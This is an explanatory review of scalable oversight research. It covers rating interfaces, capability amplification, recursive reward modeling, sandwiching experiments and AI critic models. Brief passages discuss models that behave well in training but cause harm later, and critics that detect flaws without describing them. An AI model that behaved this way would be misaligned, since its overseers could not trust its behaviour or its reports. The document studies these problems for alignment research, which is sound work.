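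Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each made five comparisons on an ordinary page and five with DxHF, and the order of the two pages varied. Accuracy rose from 61.6% on the ordinary page to 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029), and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. When the team excluded comparisons in which participants felt completely certain, which left 138 participants, the gain was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). Splitting up a task may well help most when people are struggling with it, but participants rated their certainty after choosing, so the interface may have influenced who felt unsure.

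A gain of 4.7 points is about one more correct answer in every 20 comparisons. That is still worth having, since it could double the information in each label. It is less clear how widely the gain applies. All 160 people worked from the same ten questions, so a 47-point improvement on just one question would have produced the same average. The additional time may also explain part of the difference, since no one used the ordinary page for an extra 18 seconds.

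Before this experiment, the team ran a simulation with 50 comparisons. A language model scored the helpfulness of each full answer or of its separate claims, and the noisy-rater formula turned the scores into choices, with β ranging from 0 to 10. Splitting the answers into claims gave more accurate choices than using whole answers when β was below 2. The version that also used relevance and links was the most accurate at every β tested.

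This result may come partly from summing scores instead of averaging them. The paper describes an answer's claim-based score as an average, but its formula is a sum. If β is 1 and the full texts score 0.8 and 0.6, the simulated rater picks the better answer 55% of the time. If each answer is split into ten claims that each score the same as its full text, the sums are 8 and 6, and the rater picks the better answer 88% of the time without reading any more carefully. If the simulation used sums, splitting the answers had the same effect as raising β.

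In a third test, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF. They were right 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the fading. Out of 108 judgments per version, the full version had about one more correct answer than the version without links and about four more than the version without fading. But participants rated the full version more useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without links and 3.81 without fading.

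### What counted as the right answer

The earlier preferences that counted as "right" in these experiments came from Anthropic's crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains how Bai, Jones and colleagues collected them. A crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. These choices are a sensible measure of whether a reply pleased the person who asked, but a poor measure of whether it was true. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

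Random errors in these labels would make DxHF look less useful than it is. If a label is right with probability q, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, a true gain of g is measured as (2q − 1)g. With q = 0.8, the measured 4.7 points would correspond to a true gain of about 7.8. Errors shared by the labels and the raters could make DxHF look more useful than it is. If DxHF steered people towards the kind of reply that crowdworkers liked, it would score well whether or not those replies were better. Shi and colleagues report that choices varied less with DxHF and moved closer to the consensus, which would be expected whether DxHF improved people's judgement or steered them towards what crowdworkers liked.

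The selection of questions also suited a reading aid. The team removed short replies and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, which mostly kept the usual preference for longer answers from affecting the results. It also removed questions that it judged to need professional knowledge, even "What is a logical fallacy?", and would have removed the warfarin question too. The result therefore applies to people who can judge the content but have trouble keeping track of it. It doesn't show whether DxHF helps someone who lacks a crucial fact.

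Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce bias. They told GPT-4 to use only words from the original text, but it occasionally added or changed some. Even a faithful split can mislead if, for example, the page shows "take ibuprofen" in black and "unless you are on a blood thinner" in pale grey, which makes a reasonable sentence look like dangerous advice. The full text remains available as a safeguard, but one participant warned that the analysis alone can mislead people who don't also read the entire text.

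### Using the output instead of reading it

For some outputs, it may be best to show raters the working product. A rater could read a thousand lines of code for a shopping site without noticing that the search box returns nothing, but would notice as soon as they searched for a pair of shoes.

In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether criticism from using a website makes better training data than criticism from reading its code. Two models, Inkling and Qwen, built 200 websites, and 24 people carried out tasks on them while a browser extension recorded their screens. The team then collected four sets of criticisms. One came from an AI agent that read the code, and another from an agent that used the sites. The participants wrote the third after reviewing their own recordings, and Google's Gemini model wrote the fourth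 after watching the same recordings. A coding agent used each set to repair the sites. Finally, the team trained a separate copy of each model to imitate how the repaired sites were produced, without a reward model.

The table shows the share of tasks an AI agent could complete, first on the repaired sites and then on new sites the models built after training.

| Source of criticism | Repaired sites, Inkling | Repaired sites, Qwen | New sites, Inkling | New sites, Qwen |
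|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 94% | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| AI agent reading the code | 86% | 97% | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| AI agent using the site | 86% | 95% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| People's written comments | 83% | 93% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemini watching people's recordings | 85% | 94% | 84.8% | 90.8% |

The two measures conflict. Criticism from reading the code led to the best or tied-for-best repairs but the worst results after training. Criticism from the recordings did little to improve the existing Qwen sites but produced the best new ones.

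Six people also compared pairs of new sites after trying both. On an Elo scale, the models trained on Gemini's criticisms came first, at 1,023 for Inkling and 1,014 for Qwen. The models trained on code criticism came last, at 974 and 982, and the untrained models scored 997 and 1,007. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues do not regard the order as settled. The amount of criticism also differed, with 2,979 items from the code reader and 585 from the recordings. A long list of small faults may be useful for repairing one site but not for building the next.

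An AI agent did all the code reading, so the study also doesn't compare people who read code with people who use websites. The participants' own comments, written after they had used the sites, helped Qwen a little but left Inkling completing fewer tasks than before. The best training data came from Gemini, which inferred what was wrong from where people clicked and got stuck. This makes Gemini more like an AI rater, with human behaviour as its evidence, than a display.

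## The analogy with capability amplification

Most interface improvements help once, by a fixed amount. The DxHF page raised raters' accuracy by 4.7 points, but using it again on the same comparison would not add another 4.7. Capability amplification is an attempt to give raters help that keeps growing. Raters judge an AI system's work with help from the system's previous version, developers train a better version on those judgments, and that version becomes the next helper.

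### Building a better decision-maker from a weaker one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, defined capability amplification in October 2016. He wanted a way to train systems whose goals nobody can write down precisely. He proposed defining a procedure that improves existing behaviour, rather than defining good behaviour itself.

The procedure starts from a policy, A, which is a rule that determines what a system does given what it has observed. (In this section, A is a policy, not the answer that recommended ibuprofen.) The task is to use A to build a better policy, A⁺. The builder can run many copies of A, let them consult one another, have people think about the problem, and use any other tools. The main limit is time. In Christiano's standard case, A takes one second to run and A⁺ may take a day, which is long enough to consult A 86,400 times in a row.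 One policy counts as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation they expect to meet. A⁺ can be far slower than A and use far more resources, as long as it behaves better.

Christiano's example is a question that A can't answer. A person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A returns "I don't know." So the person tries three easier questions:

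1. How do you quantify solubility? A replies that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? A replies 360 grams.
3. How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water? A replies 2 kilograms.

The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. A could supply both numbers but had not compared them. The person and A together make up A⁺. The person contributed the plan and the comparison, which required very little knowledge of chemistry.

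A rater could approach the warfarin question in the same way. She could ask A which medicines the patient takes, which painkiller each answer recommends, and whether either painkiller is dangerous with those medicines. This works only if she thinks of the last question and A answers it correctly. Longer chains of questions are also more likely to include a wrong answer. If a conclusion depends on ten replies, and A gets each one right 95% of the time independently, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

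The weak policy can also be a person with limited time. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a worker who has 15 minutes. It then considers methods that can call on such a worker at most n times to solve a harder task, such as deciding how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good. A better interface helps a worker do more in each 15-minute call, while amplification tries to accomplish more by using more calls.

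### Which policies amplification can reach

A⁺ is too slow to serve as the building block for another round, so each round ends by training a fast system to do what A⁺ does. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's approach, summarises the loop in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human, who takes part in every round, and "Distil" is the training step that turns the slow combination into a fast system.

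Christiano asked which policies such a loop could ever produce. He considered a class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B in the class that is itself reachable from A. C can therefore be reached through a chain of small improvements. Christiano's ideal is for every policy in the class to be reachable from the empty policy, which does nothing whatever it observes. Amplifying the empty policy gives whatever people and their tools can do without help from A.

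An obstruction divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper group, so that amplifying a policy from the lower group never gives a result as good as any policy in the upper group. No such chain can therefore get from the lower group to the upper one. If a policy is unreachable, some obstruction separates it from the starting point.

Christiano gave an example of a limit that repeated amplification can't overcome. He imagined that his brain stores a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to give it to him, one digit per second, and wait for his answer. Suppose the amplification procedure lasts 20 seconds. It can find f for strings of up to 20 digits but not for longer ones, and because f is random, the values for shorter strings give no clue to the rest. Another round doesn't help, because it also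 lasts 20 seconds and A, the agent being amplified, has only learned f for strings of up to 20 digits.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is arbitrary, nothing of value is lost. If it describes what the person values, Christiano thought a system could still do reasonably well by acting on a few basic wishes that are easy to learn, such as avoiding terrible outcomes and leaving people in control. The worrying case is when f contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that knowledge might lose out to one that has it.

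A better interface could raise this limit. If the person could take in two digits per second, 20 seconds would be enough for a string of 40 digits, but not 41. A more capable A would not help, because the information exists only in the person's head. The example is artificial, but a four-minute rating page also leaves too little time to learn much of what a rater knows or cares about. Other obstructions may come from a lack of understanding, as when people who don't know calculus and have one day each try to write a textbook on general relativity.

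### Where interfaces fit

Christiano defines H as the behaviour of a human together with all tools other than A. The rating page, the drug database and the code runner are therefore part of H, as are the five stages in Shi's framework, except any stage that the model in training carries out. A better interface improves H, whereas amplification leaves H unchanged and adds A, which improves with each round.

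A toy model, which is not Christiano's, shows how the two kinds of improvement interact. Let h be the skill of the person with their ordinary tools, and let s be the skill of the whole overseer. In each round the newly trained model contributes a fraction c of the previous overseer's skill:

s₀ = h, and sₙ₊₁ = h + c · sₙ

| Help from the model | Interface | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
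|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | Ordinary (h = 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| None (c = 0) | Better (h = 11) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Moderate (c = 0.5) | Ordinary (h = 10) | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
| Moderate (c = 0.5) | Better (h = 11) | 11 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 20.6 | 22 |
| Strong (c = 1.1) | Ordinary (h = 10) | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | No ceiling |

Without help from the model, the better interface adds one point, however many rounds of training follow. Moderate help raises the long-run gain to two points, because every later helper learned from a slightly better overseer. Improving h cannot remove the ceiling, because whether there is one depends on c, which combines how much skill survives the training step with how much of that skill the person can use.

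Christiano's analysis also suggests that improving H through a better interface could raise the limit of amplification as well as its starting point. Under some simplifying assumptions, endless rounds of amplification converge on one ideal policy, which H determines because each helper is built from H and an earlier helper. No computer could run this ideal policy, but the real procedure can't do anything that the ideal policy can't.

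### How far the analogy holds

Both proposals aim to help the same person judge better. An experiment can directly measure whether people judge more accurately with a new interface. Amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of A does better than a single copy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) defends this assumption by comparing the copies to a team of people. Teams often outperform individuals, and copies of A should be easier to manage because they can work one after another and have no office politics.

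The help doesn't have to be large either. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their joint answers can still train a better A. This is a good reason to expect the next round to help, but it doesn't guarantee unlimited progress. With moderate help in the table above, the overseer gains 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds 10 points.

Both proposals also try to keep the work directed at the person's aims. Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, so the person sets the goal through how they divide up the question and combine the replies. Suppose a city wants to compare two designs for its public transport. Copies of A could estimate the costs, identify which passengers each design serves badly, and look for risks. The person would decide how to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable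 one. A rater with a better page makes a similar judgment when she decides whether a warmer tone makes up for a missing detail.

In both cases the person can lose some of this control without noticing. With DxHF, the rater still chooses between answers, but a language model selects which claims to fade. In amplification, Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated A could eventually suggest the subquestions too. They also train another model to imitate the person's decisions, so that the person doesn't have to take part in every example. The goal then depends on how well that model imitates the person.

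Both approaches also assume that the help the rater lacks exists somewhere. An interface can show the rater a fact from the conversation or a database. Amplification can also work when no single source has the answer, if someone can break the question into pieces that A can handle. Ought's early experiments suggested that many people may not have this skill.

The analogy is weakest on whether the gains compound. A fixed rating interface helps raters once, so if each new model's work is harder to judge than the last's, the interface only delays the point at which raters can't keep up. Amplification would avoid this if the AI assisting the raters improved as fast as the work became harder to judge.

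### A test of compounding

In 2016 Christiano thought capability amplification was less tractable than his other research problems, and probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers. The 2018 paper, published while he was at OpenAI, nevertheless includes experiments on a version called iterated amplification. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person answers a question by asking A several subquestions, and the system records each decision the person makes.
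2. A second model learns to imitate those decisions.
3. The second model and A answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. A learns to give the same answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first A's replies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once A has learned to answer those, the person can use A's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which A then learns to answer too.

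In the experiments, a hand-written program took the place of the person. In one of the five tasks, A was given a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after a certain number of shuffles. The program could look up the result of one shuffle, so it could work out two or three without help. For 32 shuffles, it queried A for the item's position after 16, and then for where an item in that position would be after another 16. Each time A mastered a level, the number of shuffles that could be handled roughly doubled, from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and 63. A tool that let someone work through the shuffles twice as fast would double that number only once.

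Model A learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Its training used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break down a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions. This supports the idea that teaching a system how to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than teaching it every solution.

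The experiments show that help can compound when a good way to divide the problem is already known. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that people can find such a division for a medical answer or a transport plan. A shuffle also divides into exact halves, and the program loses nothing when it recombines them.

### Interfaces that improve their own designers

Interface improvements can also build on one another, though more slowly. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a programme at the Stanford Research Institute to make people better at solving complex problems. His unit of analysis was a person together with the language, artifacts and methods they had been trained to use, much like Christiano's H. Engelbart adopted the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He meant that the whole system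 would act more intelligently than the person could alone, without raising the person's native intelligence.

Most of the help Engelbart imagined came from what we would now call tools. In one scene, an architect designs a building at a screen with the help of a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". When the architect checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In a later scene, the clerk checks a written argument for inconsistencies, which is closer to what an AI assistant does.

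Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers, partly because his own researchers would be writing programs. Any tool that made programmers more effective would speed up work on the next one. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan, and advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve later ones.

The people who design rating pages could use better tools to find where raters go wrong, and then design better pages. These improvements would compound, but people would have to produce each one, whereas in iterated amplification the training loop itself produces the next helper.

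### When the interface runs on the model in training

Some interfaces are built from AI models. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) proposes interfaces that let people directly use the representations inside a machine learning model as new tools for reasoning. Whether such an interface belongs to H or to A depends on which model it uses.

DxHF uses GPT-4 to split the answers. If a developer uses DxHF to train another model and keeps the same version of GPT-4 throughout, GPT-4 is part of H, and DxHF gives a one-time gain. If each newly trained model splits the answers for the next round, DxHF becomes a form of amplification, though raters might not notice the change. The robot interface of Kompatscher and colleagues is already slightly closer to amplification, because the reward models that suggest comparisons learn from the viewer's earlier choices.

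Bridgers, Jain and colleagues define "amplified oversight" to include help from a fixed assistant as well as from one that improves. A good result with a fixed assistant doesn't show that the gains will continue. If the assistant is the model being trained, its help is more likely to contain the same mistakes as the answers under review.

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2018, lies between a better interface and full amplification. Developers first train an agent, A₁, in the usual way, from an unaided person's judgments. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps the person judge A₃, and so on. An agent could help by finding relevant information, summarising large amounts of data, or solving a smaller problem that the person sets.

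Suppose the developers want an agent that writes fantasy novels. If people had to read each novel in full, feedback would be very slow and expensive. Agents from an earlier stage could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, follow how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can judge whether the agents do them well.

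To the person giving feedback, this method looks like an interface. They still read a page and give a verdict, and a reward model still learns from that verdict. But the material on the page comes from agents that improve from one stage to the next. Leike and colleagues describe the method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where Christiano's experiments used imitation.

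The method works only if each helper's job is simpler and narrower than the job of the agent it helps to judge, and if the helpers together cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies an existing book, for example, the next agent has no reason to avoid copying. The person also does a smaller share of the work at each stage, so the method relies more and more on agents that the person no longer checks in detail.

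Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage adds one percentage point of new error and multiplies the error it inherits by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, because people catch half of the inherited mistakes, the total never exceeds 2%. If the factor is 1.5, because each helper's mistakes lead the person to make more, the total reaches about 13% by the fifth stage. An interface that makes a helper's mistakes easier to see would lower this factor, which could help more than a small one-off gain in accuracy.

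### Whether good parts make a good whole

Amplification builds one large decision-maker from many small contributions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that such a system could behave badly even if every part behaved well. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for arranging symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order, because the person doesn't know what the symbols mean. In the same way, good people who each carry out one small step can't apply their values to a plan that none of them understands.

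The problem could arise with a much simpler system than Yudkowsky had in mind. Suppose a developer gives each claim in the ibuprofen answer to a different rater. One rater confirms that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, and another confirms that taking it with food is easier on the stomach. A third reads the patient's message and notes that she takes warfarin. All three are honest and correct, but none of them considers the two drugs together, so the dangerous answer passes.

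Yudkowsky also compared amplification with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo improved by learning from its own deeper searches, and the rules of Go determined who won. Amplification of a human judge has no such external score. It can only be as good as the conclusions the judge would eventually reach with enough help and time.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures, when some process in the system searches for ways to achieve a goal that nobody intended. He hoped to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without creating one, and then repeat the step. He accepted that well-behaved agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that this would put the method "back to square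 one". He also expected that, despite the missing score, people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even with little time each.

This reply makes the claim more precise but doesn't establish it. For any particular way of combining agents, someone would have to show that no harmful search can arise. Christiano believed the underlying disagreement was about how well people can break difficult thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The shuffling experiments can't settle it, because nobody doubts that a shuffle can be broken into parts.

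Yudkowsky's objection applies less to an ordinary interface that shows one rater the whole case, as DxHF does. The objection is more serious when the interface hides the full text or when developers divide one judgment among many people.

### Secure, competitive and scalable

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano (2017) proposed three tests for any method of aligning AI. The tests are also useful for judging interfaces, because a method can improve today's reward signal and still fail all three.

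A method is **secure** if it works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's environment. The system may still perform poorly on some inputs, but Christiano hopes that a bad input would never cause it to try to hurt people, at least while they still control the hardware and the training process. For a rating page, a basic requirement would be that nobody can get a dangerous claim past the rater by wording it so that the page fades it.

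A method is **competitive** if the aligned system is about as efficient and capable as the best system that developers could build by any means. More exactly, the extra research and computation needed for alignment should grow sublinearly, so that their share of resources falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Otherwise developers who skip the method gain an advantage, and avoiding a race to the bottom would require international coordination. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that a method that made AI even ten times slower would be almost totally doomed.

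DxHF added 18 seconds to each comparison, or 500 hours of work for 100,000 comparisons. If a developer needs the same number of comparisons for a much larger model, the cost of those hours becomes a smaller share of the total cost. That share may not shrink if people have to spend longer and longer on each comparison. Amplification needs many runs of A for each training example, but the finished system answers directly, so most of the additional computation happens during training.

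A method is **scalable** if it keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano expected hand-written reward functions to fail this test, because a sufficiently sophisticated system will find where they differ from what people want. An interface that never changes is likely to fail for a similar reason, once the outputs become too difficult for its users to judge. Developers could redesign the interface for every new model, as Engelbart's approach would suggest. But Christiano warned that methods may stop being competitive if they need continual research to keep up, though he would accept continual research if it took little effort compared with the work on making AI more capable.

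Iterated amplification is an attempt to pass this last test, since the overseer grows stronger along with the system it trains. Whether it would pass depends on the questions the experiments left open, above all whether people can divide real problems into parts well enough.

A reader commenting on Christiano's essay doubted that a method has to pass all three tests, since researchers might spend years looking for a guarantee of robustness when the systems they train would have been robust enough in practice. Christiano defended the tests by arguing that people are easily too optimistic about when a partial solution will break down, and that strict tests guard against this. He also thought that if the tests turn out to be impossible to pass, it would be valuable to understand why.

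Leike and colleagues set a less demanding standard. They also want methods to be scalable and add little cost, but instead of security, they ask for a pragmatic level of trust, enough for developers to say confidently that their new systems are more aligned than the current ones. A better rating page could help meet that requirement for the next model, even if later models needed a different page.

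## AI assistants that look for flaws on the judge's behalf

An obvious first helper for recursive reward modeling is a critic, a model that reads an answer and points out its flaws. On the warfarin question, a critic might attach a note to the sixth paragraph of answer A: "The patient takes warfarin, and ibuprofen would make bleeding more likely." The rater can then look up that interaction in a minute, whereas with the ordinary page she had no reason to look.

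### Learning to criticise from people

OpenAI researchers trained an early critic to imitate human criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, chose the task of summarising one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They gathered more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and then collected training examples in rounds:

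1. A model learned to write summaries from those that paid labellers had written.
2. Labellers criticised the model's summaries, and the model learned to write criticisms too.
3. Labellers marked the model's criticisms as helpful or unhelpful, and the model learned to predict the mark.

One of the stories is about a quiet king called Steve, who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned the game.

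The third round gave the critic a way to score its own work. Asked whether a criticism is valid and helpful, the model assigns a probability to "Yes" and another to "No", and the helpfulness score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

In the main experiment, labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Half of them also saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, highest-scoring first, and could adopt any of them by pressing a button. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who had deliberately planted a fault. Labellers who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more faults. They found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers who didn't see the criticisms.

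The extra faults that labellers found with help could have been spurious, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked the criticisms. They judged 71% valid when labellers had help and 73% when labellers had none. With help, the average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

People with the critic therefore did better than people alone. Nobody knows whether they did better than the critic alone, because the experiment didn't test that. Labellers edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. In a separate comparison, though, people's criticisms were considerably more helpful than the model's. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and it differed from a rater's job because labellers listed faults instead of choosing between two answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparisons but found it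 harder to work with.

Larger models wrote summaries whose faults were harder to find, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. When a model was used to choose the better of two of its own summaries, it chose better by predicting which one had a flaw than by naming flaws for people to judge, and larger models did not narrow this gap. The model may have detected flaws that it failed to describe. It may also have relied on cues such as writing style, which can predict a flaw without revealing what it is. Either way, a rater can't safely assume that an answer shown without criticism has no faults.

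### Putting the model between two groups of people

To test whether an assistant helps, researchers need someone who knows the right answer. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using any tools or methods except help from the experts, who check the results at the end.

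The warfarin question would suit this design. Raters with no medical training would work with a model trained on medical research, and pharmacists would then grade the raters' verdicts. If the verdicts were as good as the pharmacists' own, the raters would have successfully supervised a model with far more medical knowledge than they have.

The experts have to stay out of the training completely. One reader of Cotra's proposal worried that the challenge would be too easy, since a developer could train the model on a large collection of expert medical advice. That might produce good advice, but it wouldn't show how to supervise a model when no such collection exists.

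Anthropic ran a simplified version in its 2022 study of scalable oversight. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, ranging from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any fluent adult could answer these after reading the story, so the researchers made participants less capable by giving them only five minutes.

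The assistant was an ordinary 52-billion-parameter chatbot that often made mistakes. It had not been trained as a critic, so participants had to cross-examine it to find its faults. They asked whether each option was true or false, and pressed a reset button between questions so that earlier replies could not affect later ones. For the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the text for it. They learned to trust its statements of fact more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

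| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, single answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model beat people alone and the model alone. However, the study was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring 84% or 89% without help. Those two people were more accurate than the model, so they didn't belong in the less capable group, but excluding them also removed the participants the model was least likely to help.

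Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Raters judging new material would not get this feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

A bigger concern is that the model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

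### When there are no experts left

Sandwiching depends on experts who can mark the results, but researchers hope to use it to learn about systems that no expert can check. Cotra argues that if the same tools help people at several levels of ability, in several fields, match the judgments of more capable people, there is no particular reason for the tools to stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best human to slightly above.

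This argument is stronger for small steps than for large ones. Researchers could test it by giving students, nurses and doctors the same medical model and measuring how quickly their accuracy falls as the gap in knowledge widens. If a method fails while experts can still measure the failure, developers have good reason not to rely on it later.

Success is harder to interpret. In the full design that Anthropic described, experts assess each attempt and researchers use the results to improve the method, aiming for one that eventually works on the first try without experts. But a method developed this way has only been corrected for mistakes that experts noticed.

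Another reader compared the problem to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't judge the legal details. People have had centuries to solve this, yet an owner who was also a contract expert would usually get a much better contract. Cotra thought that attempts at sandwiching could help produce the missing ideas as well as show that they are missing.

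Cotra was also unsure how much this work would reveal about a model that behaves well in training because it knows it is in training, and causes harm later. Cotra expected milder forms of such behaviour to appear first, which would give researchers a chance to study them.

### Planting bugs in code

The next OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. Saunders and colleagues had relied on people to decide whether each criticism was valid, which is hard when the criticism is obscure. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues addressed this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by training CriticGPT mostly on code with bugs whose locations they already knew.

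Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked each one against an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared four criticisms of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own descriptions. For each criticism, they answered these questions on a seven-point scale:

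- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it include a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it include a fake problem?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. CriticGPT was therefore also trained with RLHF, but people judged criticisms of code instead of the code. The planted bugs made that judging more reliable, because contractors agreed more often about whether a criticism included the planted bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

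McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These people had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The team thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries.

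The researchers also ran tests on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that contractors had already caught. Judges who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those by unaided people 63% of the time, and reviews by people working with CriticGPT to those by unaided people 60% of the time. The joint reviews covered more of the serious problems than unaided people's reviews did. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks.

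CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's effect on raters, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

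In the test that most resembled a rater's job, criticisms from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it had only one attempt at each solution, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard to tell apart. The result suggests that a more thorough review does not necessarily lead to a better choice.

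The team did not train a new coding model on judgments made with CriticGPT's help, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data. They acknowledged that a critic could remove some human biases while adding consistent ones of its own, which would not cancel out across raters.

### Real faults and invented ones

A critic that reports more problems is more likely to mention the real one, and also more likely to mention something that isn't a problem at all. Suppose a critic has four possible faults to report, and the chances that they are real are 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%. If it reports the likeliest ones first, the expected totals are:

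| Faults reported | Real | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The last two reports add 0.4 real faults and 1.6 invented ones. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern in their critics and built a way to control it. For each piece of code, a search procedure repeatedly makes CriticGPT quote another passage and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate reviews. The procedure then chooses the review with the highest value of

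reward model score + m × number of passages quoted

Raising m favours longer reviews, which list more real bugs and more invented ones. The team didn't know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

Having contractors edit CriticGPT's draft reviews improved the balance between completeness and false alarms. The contractors often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own, which helps explain why the joint reviews had fewer false alarms but were no more complete.

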